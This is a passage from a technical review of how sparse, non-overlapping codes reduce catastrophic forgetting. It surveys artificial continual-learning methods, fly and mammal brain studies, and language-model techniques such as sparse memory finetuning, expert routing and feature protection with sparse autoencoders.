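The network first learns new classes using Abbasi and colleagues' form of dropout, which favours less-used units. Semantic dropout then stabilises the resulting activation pattern. In the trained network, cats and dogs shared many active units, as did cars and trucks, even though cars were in the first task and trucks in the last.

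*Dynamically Modular and Sparse General Continual Learning* (Varma, Arani and Zonooz, 2023) describes Dynamos, which trains small modules to switch a network's filters on or off for each image. A module receives a reward for switching filters off when the network's answer is right, and a penalty when the answer is wrong. Another part of the loss makes filter selections more similar for images of the same class and less similar for images of different classes. With 500 stored images, Dynamos scored 97.2% on class-incremental split MNIST and 84.8% on a similar sequence of photographed house numbers. An earlier system that also selected filters for each image scored 94.0% and 67.5%.

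To measure what unit selection contributes, we need to compare these scores with those of the same system without it. *Semantic-Aware Representation Learning for Lifelong Learning* (Sarfraz, Arani and Zonooz, 2025) provides a further comparison with a newer system, SARL, which applies top-k activation separately at each position in the image. All scores below are from tests without task labels. The networks stored 200 images for CIFAR-10 and 500 for MNIST-360, a stream of gradually rotating digits in which each example appears once.

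| What was added | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k filters, to replay (SCoMMER) | CIFAR-10 | 44.8% | 49.4% |
| Top-k filters, to replay and long-term memory (SCoMMER) | CIFAR-10 | 61.9% | 67.4% |
| Semantic dropout, to all of these (SCoMMER) | CIFAR-10 | 67.4% | 69.2% |
| Top-k at each position, to replay (SARL) | CIFAR-10 | 44.8% | 58.2% |
| Selection of filters, to replay (Dynamos) | MNIST-360 | 88.2% | 90.5% |

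Choosing units helped every time, but usually by only two to six points. Adding top-k filters to replay alone helped by less than the variation between runs. The other components helped more. SCoMMER's long-term memory added 17 points to plain replay, and on MNIST-360, replay raised accuracy from 19% to 88% before any filters were selected.

SARL's 13-point gain is the exception, but lower overlap may not explain it. Taken literally, the paper's description of its top-k setting means that 80% of the activities at each position survive, which is far from sparse. Sarfraz and colleagues also compared the average codes of different classes in networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 at once. With top-k activation, the similarity between animals and vehicles rose slightly, from 0.81 to 0.83, and the similarity among animals rose more, from 0.84 to 0.89. Top-k activation seems to have grouped related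 classes more tightly without moving the groups apart.

The complete SARL system builds on this by pulling the codes of new classes towards those of similar old classes and away from the rest. It also keeps old codes and outputs close to their earlier values. With 200 stored images, it reached 71.0% on CIFAR-10, 49.0% on CIFAR-100 and 29.0% on Tiny ImageNet. SPARC, which uses separate subnetworks and stores no images, scored 49.0% on CIFAR-100 and 32.3% on Tiny ImageNet.

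SARL and SPARC reach similar final accuracy on CIFAR-100, but SARL does better on new tasks and forgets more. SARL averaged 76.5% on each new task and then lost 33.8 points to forgetting. A version of SPARC that finished at 53.5% averaged 64.2% on new tasks and lost 13.4 points.

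## Evidence from brains

The fly model and several other networks that forget little take their design from brains. Such models can show that sparse codes would reduce forgetting, but not that any brain uses them for this, which is harder to test. Recordings can show that few neurons respond to each input and that different inputs activate different neurons. To show that this protects memories, researchers would have to make the codes overlap more and check whether new learning then damages old memories.

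### The fruit fly's mushroom body

The clearest evidence comes from the mushroom body, where fruit flies store memories of smells. Li, Lindsey and colleagues (2020) mapped its connections from electron microscope images in *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function*. On each side of the brain, 126 projection neurons carry information about smells to about 2,000 Kenyon cells, though about 8% of Kenyon cells receive mainly visual input. A Kenyon cell receives input from six projection neurons on average and fires only if several of them are active at once.

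The wiring suggests that Kenyon cells should respond rarely, and recordings confirm it. According to *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination* (Lin, Bygrave and colleagues, 2014), many projection neurons respond to most odours, but only 5–10% of Kenyon cells (100 to 200 cells) respond to any given odour.

Learning then changes only some of the synapses (connections between neurons) that these cells make. According to Shen and colleagues, when an odour comes with an electric shock, the fly's brain releases dopamine, which weakens the synapses from the active Kenyon cells to an output neuron that promotes approach. The fly then tends to avoid the odour. The fly model strengthens weights where the real fly weakens synapses, but neither changes the connections from silent cells.

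A single inhibitory neuron on each side of the brain, called APL, keeps the code sparse. Kenyon cells excite APL, which inhibits all of them. Lin and colleagues bred flies whose APL neurons stopped sending signals at 32 °C but worked normally at 21 °C. With APL blocked, more Kenyon cells responded to most odours, and the codes for different odours became more alike.

The researchers then tested how blocking the APL neurons affected learning. Each fly smelled one odour while receiving shocks, and five minutes later chose between that odour and another. In the hard version, both odours were mixtures of the same two chemicals, one in a ratio of 4:1 and the other 1:4. In the easy version, the second odour was an unrelated chemical. Flies with both APL neurons blocked did worse than other flies on the hard version but equally well on the easy one, so they could still learn. The genetic method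 affected APL neurons at random, so the researchers had to dissect all 694 flies afterwards to find which had both neurons blocked.

Imaging helps explain the difference. Blocking APL made the code for the punished mixture denser in both versions, but it made that code more similar only to the code for the other mixture, not to the code for the unrelated chemical. Overlap between codes mattered more than sparsity, as it did in French's voting network.

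Lin and colleagues acknowledge that blocking APL might have impaired discrimination in some other way. To rule this out, they would have had to activate chosen sets of Kenyon cells with a known overlap, which was not possible in 2014. A bigger limitation is that each fly learned about only one odour, so the experiment showed that a memory spread to a similar odour but could not show whether new learning erased it. Shared synapses could cause both effects, so the result makes interference through overlap more plausible. To test it directly, researchers could train flies on one odour, block APL while the flies learn a second, then restore APL and test the first. Cooling the flies usually restores the blocked neurons, although recovery is not always complete.

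More Kenyon cell activity does not always impair learning. In earlier experiments, reducing how much inhibitory transmitter APL makes improved learning of dissimilar odours. Lin and colleagues found that this milder treatment raised Kenyon cell activity slightly but left the codes about as sparse and distinct as before.

An even sparser code would have disadvantages. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (2024) points out that with one Kenyon cell per odour, a fly would miss an odour whenever that cell failed to fire. Some overlap also helps the fly recognise an odour when its Kenyon cells respond slightly differently each time.

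Overlap between Kenyon cell codes doesn't fully determine how specific a memory is. *Flexible specificity of memory in Drosophila depends on a comparison between choices* (2023) found similar overlap in all three main types of Kenyon cell. Yet flies could learn to tell very similar odours apart through one compartment of the mushroom body but not another. In the compartment that supported this learning, the output neuron's response to a switch between two odours also differed from what the Kenyon cells' activity would predict.

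### The dentate gyrus and the cerebellum

The closest counterpart in mammals is the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, which is essential for remembering events. Neuroscientists think the dentate gyrus performs pattern separation, turning similar inputs into less similar codes. Its granule cells outnumber the neurons in the neighbouring cortex that send them input, and inhibition keeps most granule cells silent. Only a few per cent are active when a rodent is in any one place.

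David Marr suggested in 1971 that the hippocampus uses sparse codes so that it can learn quickly without damaging earlier memories. In *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory*, O'Reilly and Norman support this idea with recordings that show much sparser firing in the hippocampus than in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and with mathematical analyses that show sparser codes overlap less. Sparse codes can still overlap, though, as they can in artificial networks.

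There is also some causal evidence. Mice whose granule cells lack a receptor needed for strengthening synapses can still learn to fear a chamber where they received a shock, but they have more trouble telling it apart from a similar, safe one. This resembles the result in flies and has the same limitation, since the experiment tests discrimination rather than forgetting. A second limitation is that removing the receptor changes how granule cells learn, not how many of them are active.

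The cerebellum, which helps control movement, gives weaker support. Li and colleagues call its circuit strikingly similar to the mushroom body's. Each of its granule cells receives input from only a few neurons, and learning changes the synapses through which granule cells drive the output neurons. Theories from around 1970 assumed that few granule cells would be active at once. The cells are tiny and tightly packed, so for decades researchers could record from only a few at a time. Once imaging let them record from many at once in awake mice and young zebrafish, they often found large shares of the cells active during movement and learning.

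This kind of imaging measures calcium, which rises and falls more slowly than neurons fire. Cells that fire one after another can therefore appear active together, so the codes may be sparser than they look. Li and colleagues still describe the cerebellum's codes as sparse, but they mapped the fly's brain and did not measure activity in the cerebellum. Similar wiring does not show that the two circuits' codes are equally sparse.

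### A fast learner beside a slow one

The best-known account of how brains avoid catastrophic forgetting relies on two learning systems, not on sparse codes alone. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that the mammalian hippocampus stores each new experience quickly, while the neocortex slowly learns the structure that many experiences share. The hippocampus later reactivates its recent memories, and each time the neocortex changes a little. This mixes new memories with older ones, much as replay does in an artificial network.

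The hippocampus and neocortex avoid interference differently. The hippocampus has to learn from single events, so it needs codes that overlap little. The neocortex uses overlapping codes, which let it generalise, and relies on small learning steps and training that mixes old and new material to preserve earlier learning.

The main evidence comes from brain damage. In 1957, Scoville and Milner described a patient, HM, who had lost large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of the brain in an operation. HM could barely form new memories of events and had lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but kept older memories and normal intelligence. In some other severe cases, the memory loss reaches back 15 years or more. Patients with such damage can still learn skills through practice, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror.

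Animal experiments allow better control over timing. In two studies of rats, damage to the hippocampus within a day of learning reduced performance to chance, while later damage did much less harm. McClelland and colleagues argue that the memory outside the hippocampus must become stronger over time, because damaged animals can remember older material better than newer material. This could not happen if the brain made a temporary and a permanent copy of each memory at the start and both merely faded.

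Lesions like these are good evidence for two systems, but they provide little evidence about codes, because removing the hippocampus removes its sparse codes along with everything else it does. An experiment to test the codes would have to leave the hippocampus working and change only how much its codes overlap.

Recordings support the idea of reactivation. In a 2026 study reported by Neuroscience News, researchers at New York University recorded from the hippocampus and cortex of freely moving animals. Hippocampal cells that were active while the animals were awake repeated their activity patterns during sleep, in brief bursts called sharp-wave ripples. This replay could protect memories even when their codes overlap, which makes it hard to tell from normal behaviour how much of the protection comes from sparsity.

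Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, question the account's other claim, that the neocortex needs distributed codes to generalise. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to repeat lists of three-letter words. After training on 30 of the 1,000 possible words, it failed on new ones, but after training on 300 it did very well. The network trained on 300 words had developed units that each responded to a single letter. Words with letters in common still shared units, and this overlap let the network generalise even though each unit was highly selective. The simulation shows that a network with selective units can generalise, but it does not show that the neocortex works this way.

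### Separate and shared neurons in the cortex

Some recordings from the neocortex show little overlap between the neurons active in different tasks. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) reviews an experiment in which macaques learned to sort the same animal pictures in two different ways. In the prefrontal cortex, which helps select the right behaviour for a task, 29% of neurons were active in only one of the sorting tasks and 2% in both. In the parietal cortex of mice that had learned two tasks, over half of the neurons were active in at least one task, and far fewer in both.

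The overlap in the macaque data may be low simply because each task uses few neurons, rather than because the brain actively separates the tasks. If the 29% divided evenly between the two tasks, each task would involve about 16.5% of the neurons, and two sets of that size chosen at random would share about 2.7% of the neurons.

Human brains also appear to separate tasks. In another experiment that Flesch and colleagues review, volunteers decided whether to plant trees in two gardens. Leafiness determined whether a tree would grow in one garden, and branchiness in the other. Brain scans showed that the activity patterns for the two features were at right angles. Such patterns can limit interference even if both tasks use the same neurons, as the codes (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. The scans cannot show whether the tasks used the same neurons or different ones, because each measurement combines the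 activity of many neurons.

Shi, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Joint sparse coding and temporal dynamics support context reconfiguration*, measured overlap between the neurons that were active under two rules in the prefrontal cortex of mice. The mice learned to sort striped patterns by either the width or the angle of the stripes, and then had to switch to the other rule. Of the 100 most active neurons under one rule, 32 were also among the 100 most active under the other. Randomly swapping trials between the two rules raised this number to 61, so the most active neurons did differ between the rules to some extent.

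This is still a lot of overlap, since two random sets of 100 from the 2,306 recorded neurons would share only about four. The mice also learned the rules at different times, so some of the difference could come from gradual changes in the neurons rather than from the rules. The study did not test whether mice with less overlap remembered the first rule better.

To study forgetting, Shi and colleagues turned to artificial networks. Spiking networks, whose units build up activity over time and send a signal only when they reach a threshold, forgot less than ordinary networks and had less overlap between tasks. To separate the effects of sparsity and timing, the researchers then added each to an ordinary network:

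- A threshold at one stage of the network made little difference or did harm.
- Thresholds at two stages clearly reduced forgetting, but barely changed the overlap between tasks.
- A memory of recent activity did not help without sparsity.
- Sparsity at one stage together with this memory came close to the spiking network's accuracy, and it lowered the overlap.

The second result seems to contradict the theory, because sparsity helped without reducing overlap. This may be because Shi and colleagues again compared only the 100 most active units for each task. Thresholds silence weakly active units, which can reduce the total activity that two codes share without changing which 100 units are most active. A measure that included every unit might have shown less overlap.

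### Overlapping memories and separate dendrites

Brains sometimes seem to benefit from overlap. Memories that form close together in time tend to share neurons, and in mice, recalling one can bring back the other. *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories* (2025) traced this sharing to dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive most of their input. In mice, two linked memories activated overlapping sets of dendritic branches, and new synapses tended to grow on the shared branches. Caldwell explains in an Ohio State news article that forming one memory primes the dendrites for a few hours to take part in the next, while memories formed weeks apart remain separate.

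If the only goal were to prevent interference, the brain should direct the second memory to unused branches instead of reusing the first memory's, as Abbasi and colleagues' dropout does with units. Linking related experiences may be worth some risk of interference. But sharing branches does not mean the overlap is harmless, since two linked memories can still be less accurate than if they were separate.

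Brains can also protect the synapses themselves. Flesch and colleagues describe mice that learned to run forwards and backwards. The two skills produced new dendritic spines, the small bumps where synapses form, on different branches, and many of these spines lasted for the rest of the animals' lives. MIT's *Finding some stability in adaptable brains* reports that some synapses in young mice become stable after early visual experience, but never do so if the mice spend their first weeks in the dark. The Zuckerman Institute's *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells* (2026) attributes continual learning in electric fish to a combination of fast and slow changes in connections. Because mechanisms like these may also protect memories, good memory in an animal with sparse codes is weak evidence that sparsity is responsible.

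*Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity* (Onasch, Miehl and colleagues, *Neuron*, 2026) presents a model in which assemblies share neurons but use separate synapses. An assembly is a group of strongly connected neurons that become active together. Each simulated neuron has several dendritic branches, and inhibition that depends on the context determines which branches can learn. A neuron that belongs to two assemblies could store its connections for the first on one branch and those for the second on another. While the neuron learns the second assembly, inhibition stops the first branch from changing.

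The two assemblies can therefore overlap without interfering. According to SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), a summary from the research group's cluster in Munich, the simulated assemblies survived later learning and could be recalled from part of the original input. The network also used sounds to distinguish images that looked the same. Like context-dependent gating, the mechanism needs a signal that identifies the context, and the wrong signal would leave the wrong branches open to change.

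The mechanism still needs experimental confirmation, as The Transmitter's *How brains prevent 'catastrophic forgetting'* (2026) notes, but some of its assumptions have support. *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) reports a study in which dendrites stored information about the past independently of the rest of the neuron. Some of the evidence that inhibition can control learning on a branch comes from another simulation, in which inhibition on a dendrite could completely block the signals that trigger learning there (Wilmes, Sprekeler and Schreiber, 2016, *Inhibition as a Binary Switch for Excitatory Plasticity in Pyramidal Neurons*). To test the whole mechanism in an animal, researchers would have to remove the inhibition from branches that hold an old memory, teach the animal something new, and check whether the old memory suffers.

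## Experiments on large language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Most are transformers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens' codes to each token's code, and a feedforward network then processes each code separately. A dense transformer uses every weight to process every token, so training on one text can change the model's predictions for any other.

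### Memory layers and sparse memory finetuning

One remedy is to put new knowledge in a part of the model where each token uses only a few weights. A memory layer replaces a feedforward network with a large table of slots, each with a key and a value, both trainable vectors. The layer turns a token's code into a query, finds the k slots whose keys match the query best, and outputs a weighted average of their values. This is top-k activation in a very wide layer, with the slots as units, the keys as incoming weights and the values as the read-out.

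*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters and one such layer, halfway up. The table has a million slots, and each token uses at most 128 of them. Training on new text has four steps:

1. Run a batch of the new text through the model and count how often it uses each slot.
2. Give each slot a score that is high if the batch uses it often and general text uses it rarely.
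3. Select the t slots with the highest scores.
4. Take a gradient step that changes only the values in those slots.

The score is TF-IDF, which search engines use to find the words that best characterise a document:

score(i) = c(i)/C · log((B + 1)/(b(i) + 1))

Here c(i) is the number of times the batch uses slot i, and C is the batch's total number of slot uses. B is the number of background batches (1,000 in the paper), which hold general text like that used in pretraining, and b(i) is the number of background batches that use slot i. A slot that accounts for 1% of a batch's slot uses scores 0.01 · log(1001/10), or about 0.046, if only 9 background batches use it. It scores about 0.007 if 499 use it, and zero if all of them do.

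The method freezes the keys and the rest of the model, so a given text always selects the same slots. The slots therefore form a fixed sparse code with a trainable read-out, as in the fruit fly model. Training on a new text can change the model's predictions for an old text only through slots that both texts use.

In the main test, a model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, with each batch made up of 64 paraphrases of a single fact. Sparse memory finetuning updated 500 memory slots per batch (t = 500). The model then answered questions from NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap between its answers and the correct ones, fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when every weight of an ordinary model was trained on the same facts, and by 71% with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added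 to them. Sparse memory finetuning learned the new facts at least as well as either of the other methods.

The comparison was not quite even. The model with the memory layer started with a higher score, and each method used the optimiser that suited it best: SGD for sparse memory finetuning, and AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the other two. But sparse memory finetuning also forgot less when all three used AdamW. With SGD, LoRA's best run scored 0.58 on the new facts, compared with over 0.7 for sparse memory finetuning, and its NaturalQuestions score still fell from about 0.14 to 0.09.

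A more informative comparison is between two versions of the memory model, one that trained only the top t slots and one that trained every slot a batch used. The second version learned the facts about equally well but forgot more. Both versions had equally sparse codes and differed only in which active slots were trained. Some slots probably help with grammar or other general purposes, so almost any text uses them. They resemble the "greedy" units that Bricken and colleagues found when they removed parts of SDMLP. Sparse codes were therefore not enough to prevent forgetting, because they still overlapped in these slots.

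Other variations support this explanation. Choosing slots by how often the batch used them, ignoring the background text, also increased forgetting, and the difference was larger when only 50 slots could change. Using the trivia questions as the background text made forgetting much worse, because the score no longer identified the slots needed for other kinds of text.

A single fact needs few slots. In the paper, all the paraphrases of a fact and the question about it typically had 100 to 500 slots in common. For a fact about a swimmer's four-year ban, the number was 477, but training only 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly.

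In a second test, the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, one at a time, with t raised to 10,000. The model could learn the material equally well with all three methods, but it again forgot much less with sparse memory finetuning. Both tests concern facts, which a model could instead look up in a database. The paper suggests trying reasoning and coding next, where looking things up is harder.

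Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added memory layers to an existing model, Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters. They replaced the feedforward networks in three layers, which damaged the model, and then trained the new layers on general conversations until it recovered. They also tried a different score:

score(i) = p(i) · log(p(i)/q(i))

where p(i) is the slot's share of all slot uses in the batch and q(i) is its usual share in background text. TF-IDF never selects a slot that appears in every background batch. This score can, if the batch uses the slot more heavily than usual.

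TF-IDF preserved NaturalQuestions performance better when the model learned trivia facts, while the new score worked better on SimpleQA, the set of questions behind the Wikipedia test. Training all the weights made the model worse at mathematics in both cases, but this is a weak comparison because the model also learned little of the new material. Using three memory layers also weakens the protection against forgetting, because changing values in the lowest layer alters the input to the two above it, where an old text may then select different slots.

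### Routing tokens to experts

Many large language models use only some of their weights for each token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feedforward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Designers adopted this to save computation, but it could also reduce forgetting if old and new material went to different experts.

Chu, Pai and Ma (2026), in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, compared a dense model, an ordinary mixture of experts, and a sparser design called NESTOR. The ordinary mixture sends each token to 3 of 24 experts. NESTOR also divides attention into eight columns, each with its own attention weights and experts. A router assigns each token to some of the columns, and within each column the token can attend only to earlier tokens in that column. The number of active columns rises from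 three in the first block of layers to all eight in the last.

The three models had reached similar losses in pretraining. Chu and colleagues trained a copy of each on half a billion tokens of books, and further copies on mathematics, computer code and German. All three learned the new material about equally well. The table shows how much their loss on the pretraining text rose, averaged over the four subjects and scaled so that the mixture of experts is 100 in each column.

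| Model | Forgetting without replay | Forgetting with 25% replay |
|---|---|---|
| NESTOR | 97 | 95 |
| Mixture of experts | 100 | 100 |
| Dense | 121 | 113 |

Without replay, the mixture of experts forgot about 17% less than the dense model, and NESTOR's extra sparsity reduced forgetting by only another 3%. When a quarter of the training tokens came from the pretraining text, forgetting fell by about 70% in all three models, but new learning also fell by about 6%.

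Even the 17% may not come entirely from sparsity. Chu and colleagues froze the routers of the two sparse models during the new training but trained every weight of the dense model. The dense model also used twice as many weights for each token as the sparse models. Chu and colleagues did not report how many experts the old and new texts shared.

Routing to experts offers limited protection against forgetting, as a rough calculation shows. If a router picked 3 of 24 experts at random, two tokens would share no experts about 66% of the time. But each expert would receive an eighth of all tokens, and after 100 tokens the chance that a given expert had received none would be about one in 600,000. Training on half a billion tokens would therefore change every expert. Real routers do not choose at random, but their designers balance the load across experts, partly to avoid experts that are never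 used, the equivalent of dead units. To protect earlier learning, a router would have to send all the tokens on a subject to a few experts and keep other subjects away from them.

Chu and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which new material uses only one column. The other columns never change, so the knowledge that depends on them is preserved. In the corresponding mixture of experts, old knowledge is damaged because all tokens share the same attention weights, and the damage grows with the overlap between the directions that old and new material use. The real NESTOR is further from this ideal because every token uses all eight columns in its last block, which may partly explain why its advantage is small.

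### Protecting sparse features in a dense model

Three groups tried to get some of the benefits of sparse codes without changing a model's design. Their methods build on the idea that a network represents each feature of its input, such as a topic or a grammatical form, as a direction in a layer's activity. A network can represent more features than it has units if the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Each unit then contributes to many features. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, found that the typical feedforward unit in the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 contributes to 500 to 1,350 features, depending on the layer. Protecting a unit's weights to preserve one feature therefore restricts hundreds of others.

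A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's dense activity as a short list of active features, so a training penalty can protect some features and leave others free to change. Ning and colleagues use sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features at three layers of Gemma 2. The autoencoders stay frozen, and the finished model runs without them. One version of the method keeps no data from earlier tasks.

First, the method runs the new task's examples through the original model and averages each feature's activity. It scales these averages so that the largest is 1. It then adds to each feature's score the scores of its ten most similar features, each multiplied by its similarity to that feature. For example, if one feature scores 0.8, another scores 0.1, and the similarity of their directions is 0.5, the second feature's score rises to 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.5. The result, capped at 1, is the feature's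 relevance, m_i.

During training, the method measures drift, d_i, which is how far feature i's activity on the new examples has moved, on average, from its activity in the original model. Two penalties then join the ordinary loss:

protect = average over features of (1 − m_i) · max(0, d_i − ε_s)²

guide = average over features of max(0, ε_p · m_i − d_i)²

The first penalty discourages features irrelevant to the task from drifting by more than ε_s. The second encourages relevant features to move by at least ε_p, so the model cannot avoid the first penalty by learning nothing. In their tests on Llama 3.1, Ning and colleagues set ε_s to 0.15 and ε_p to 0.032. An irrelevant feature that has drifted by 0.25 is then 0.10 over its limit and adds 0.10² = 0.01 to the sum that is averaged for the first penalty. A fully relevant feature that has moved only 0.012 is 0.02 short and adds 0.02² = 0.0004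 to the sum for the second. Each penalty has its own weight.

This version does not track which features earlier tasks used. If an old task and a new one rely on the same feature, training on the new task can change that feature, which may reduce performance on the old task. The method mainly keeps the new task from using features it did not need at the start, so it limits the overlap that training adds but does not reduce existing overlap.

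A second version stores the model's internal activity on 200 examples from each earlier task. It penalises changes to any feature on those examples and applies the guide penalty to new examples. Zhang and colleagues had used a similar store in SAE-FD. Their penalty discourages changes to the overall direction of the feature code and to the strength of each feature that was active when they stored the example.

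The table shows average final scores, from 0 to 1, on the eight tasks of TRACE and on MedCL, a sequence of ten biomedical tasks. All results are from Ning and colleagues. O-LoRA adds separate matrices for each task, in directions at right angles to those of earlier tasks.

| Method | TRACE, Gemma 2 | TRACE, Llama 3.1 | MedCL, Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.379 | 0.556 | 0.482 |
| EWC | 0.524 | 0.564 | 0.477 |
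| Feature protection, no stored data | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.501 |
| SAE-FD | 0.565 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| Feature protection, stored activity | 0.559 | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| O-LoRA | 0.627 | 0.602 | 0.509 |

Without stored data, feature protection did slightly better than EWC in all three tests, though with Gemma 2 on TRACE the difference was within the variation between runs. Feature protection needs 197 kilobytes per task, compared with 6.5 gigabytes for EWC. With Gemma 2 on TRACE, replaying a tenth of each earlier task's examples gave almost the same score, 0.542. O-LoRA scored highest on that test, partly because it learned the new tasks better, but it adds weights with every task. On MedCL, feature protection with stored activity scored much higher than the other methods.

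Ning and colleagues also tested whether tasks are easier to separate by feature than by unit. For pairs of tasks, they took the features and feedforward units most important to each and trained a classifier to predict the task from the direction of a feature or unit. The classifier scored 0.88 for features on TRACE and 0.50 for units, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In another test, protecting one task's most important units restricted the other task's features 91% as much as the protected task's own features. Protecting features instead lowered this to 43% on TRACE, but only to 61% on MedCL, where the tasks have more in common. These results fit the superposition explanation, but the researchers selected units by their effect on the loss and features by their activity, so the two selections are not fully comparable.

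The sparse features' contribution to the final scores is less clear. Zhang and colleagues compared SAE-FD with a version that matched the stored activity directly, without an autoencoder. On TRACE, with the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna, direct matching reached 51.3% and SAE-FD 53.5%. The best published result they cite for Vicuna was 43.4%, so most of the improvement over earlier work did not require sparse features. With Mistral, the two methods had about the same final accuracy, but SAE-FD lost 1.5 points to forgetting, compared with 3.3 for direct matching. Adjusting the strength of the penalty during training also reduced forgetting, from 2.4 points to 0.5 with Llama 2.

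Tests on image networks point the same way. Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, train a new sparse autoencoder after each task. They use it to find the directions in which a small change to an image's dense code would most alter its sparse code, and penalise later movement in those directions. They then compared these directions with others in pretrained networks that also used replay:

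| Protected directions | Bird photographs | Artistic renderings | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.7% | 61.1% | 71.7% |
| Directions in which the codes vary most | 71.6% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| Directions that the classifier uses most | 67.3% | 56.7% | 77.3% |
| From the sparse autoencoder | 72.6% | 61.4% | 76.1% |

The sparse autoencoder was best or tied for best on the first two datasets, but random directions came within two points of it on both. On CIFAR-100, the classifier's own directions did better than the autoencoder. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from holding old codes in place, with a smaller part coming from the choice of directions.

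These methods also leave the model's own codes dense. A sparse autoencoder describes the activity sparsely, but every token still passes through the same weights. The results show that sparse features can be useful for choosing what to protect, but not that a language model with sparse codes would forget less.

### Forgetting as a change in features

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) explains forgetting in terms of features. It describes each feature by a vector φ, whose direction shows how the layer represents the feature and whose length shows how strongly. Later training can rotate the vector or change its length. This can cause forgetting if the vector turns towards those of other features, if it shrinks, or if the read-out no longer matches it.

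The first two make a feature harder for any read-out to recover. Masip and colleagues measure this with the feature's capacity:

C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

The sum in the capacity formula includes feature i itself. Two features at right angles each have a capacity of 1. If both vectors have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, each capacity is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If the first vector then shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5 and the other's rises to 0.94. A mismatch with the read-out is easier to repair than a loss of capacity, because retraining the read-out can restore the answers.

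Masip and colleagues show that, in a simplified linear model, the best case is when two tasks activate entirely different features. Training on the second task then leaves the first task's features unchanged, except that weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training, can still weaken them. The worst case is when two tasks activate the same features but need them for opposite answers, like the mavericks in French's voting experiment. Simulations matched both predictions. But when the researchers added layers below the features, even tasks with entirely different features interfered with each other. A feature in a deep network depends on weights in every layer beneath it, so separate codes in one layer do not protect it completely.

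Masip and colleagues then studied a transformer for images as it learned the five tasks of split CIFAR-10, with task labels available at test time. The angles between its important features changed little, and it forgot mainly because old features weakened. This is consistent with the theory, because overlap between feature directions differs from overlap between codes. All the important features stayed active in every task, so the tasks' codes overlapped, and new training could weaken features that old tasks needed. The researchers call these results preliminary. Without task labels, the directions also overlapped more.

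### Output embeddings of rarely seen tokens

The read-out can also cause much of the forgetting by itself. A language model's read-out has a row of weights, called an output embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. The model multiplies each row by the final code, h, to get a score, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the model gives token t a probability of p_t, the gradient for t's row is (p_t − 1) · h when t is the correct next token and p_t · h when it is not. Every training step therefore lowers the score of every token except the correct one, including tokens that never occur in the new text.

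For a token that never occurs, p_t is tiny, so plain SGD would hardly move its row. Adam removes this protection. It changes each weight by

η · m / (√v + ε)

where m and v are running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. If the gradient is always 10⁻⁶, then m and √v are both 10⁻⁶, and the step is 99% of the learning rate η. A gradient a thousand times larger would produce almost the same step. Because a missing token's gradients keep pushing its score down, these steps add up.

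*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) tested how much forgetting this causes by freezing parts of models as they learned Korean. In five models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting and did not reduce learning. Freezing the same number of weights between the input and output embeddings prevented at most 12%.

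They then raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings only. In the example above, this shrinks the step to about 1% of the learning rate. In seven models with up to 12 billion parameters, the change prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting, usually without reducing how much the models learned. In two of six runs with one model, though, the change had little benefit and the model learned less Korean.

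This finding only partly supports the overlap explanation. As in any linear read-out, training a missing token's row on new text changes the token's score on old text only if the codes for the two texts share active units. The damage therefore requires overlap, but the remedy does not reduce overlap. Han and colleagues obtained similar results by updating a token's row only when the token appeared in the current batch, much as the fly model leaves the weights of absent classes unchanged.

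Reversing the damage afterwards is harder than preventing it. When Han and colleagues removed the shared movement of the missing tokens' rows in the output embeddings, they recovered less than 5% of what the model had forgotten. Other changes made during training had partly compensated for that movement, so removing it left those changes with nothing to offset. Palit and colleagues had more success when they subtracted a shared shift from a model's internal states.

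How much a model forgets depends on which tokens are rare or absent in the new text. Han and colleagues counted how often the correct next token in old text was one that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the new training data. For one model, this share was 34% when the new data were mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. Loss on old text followed the same order, rising by 0.04 for mathematics, 0.08 for code and 0.66 for Korean.

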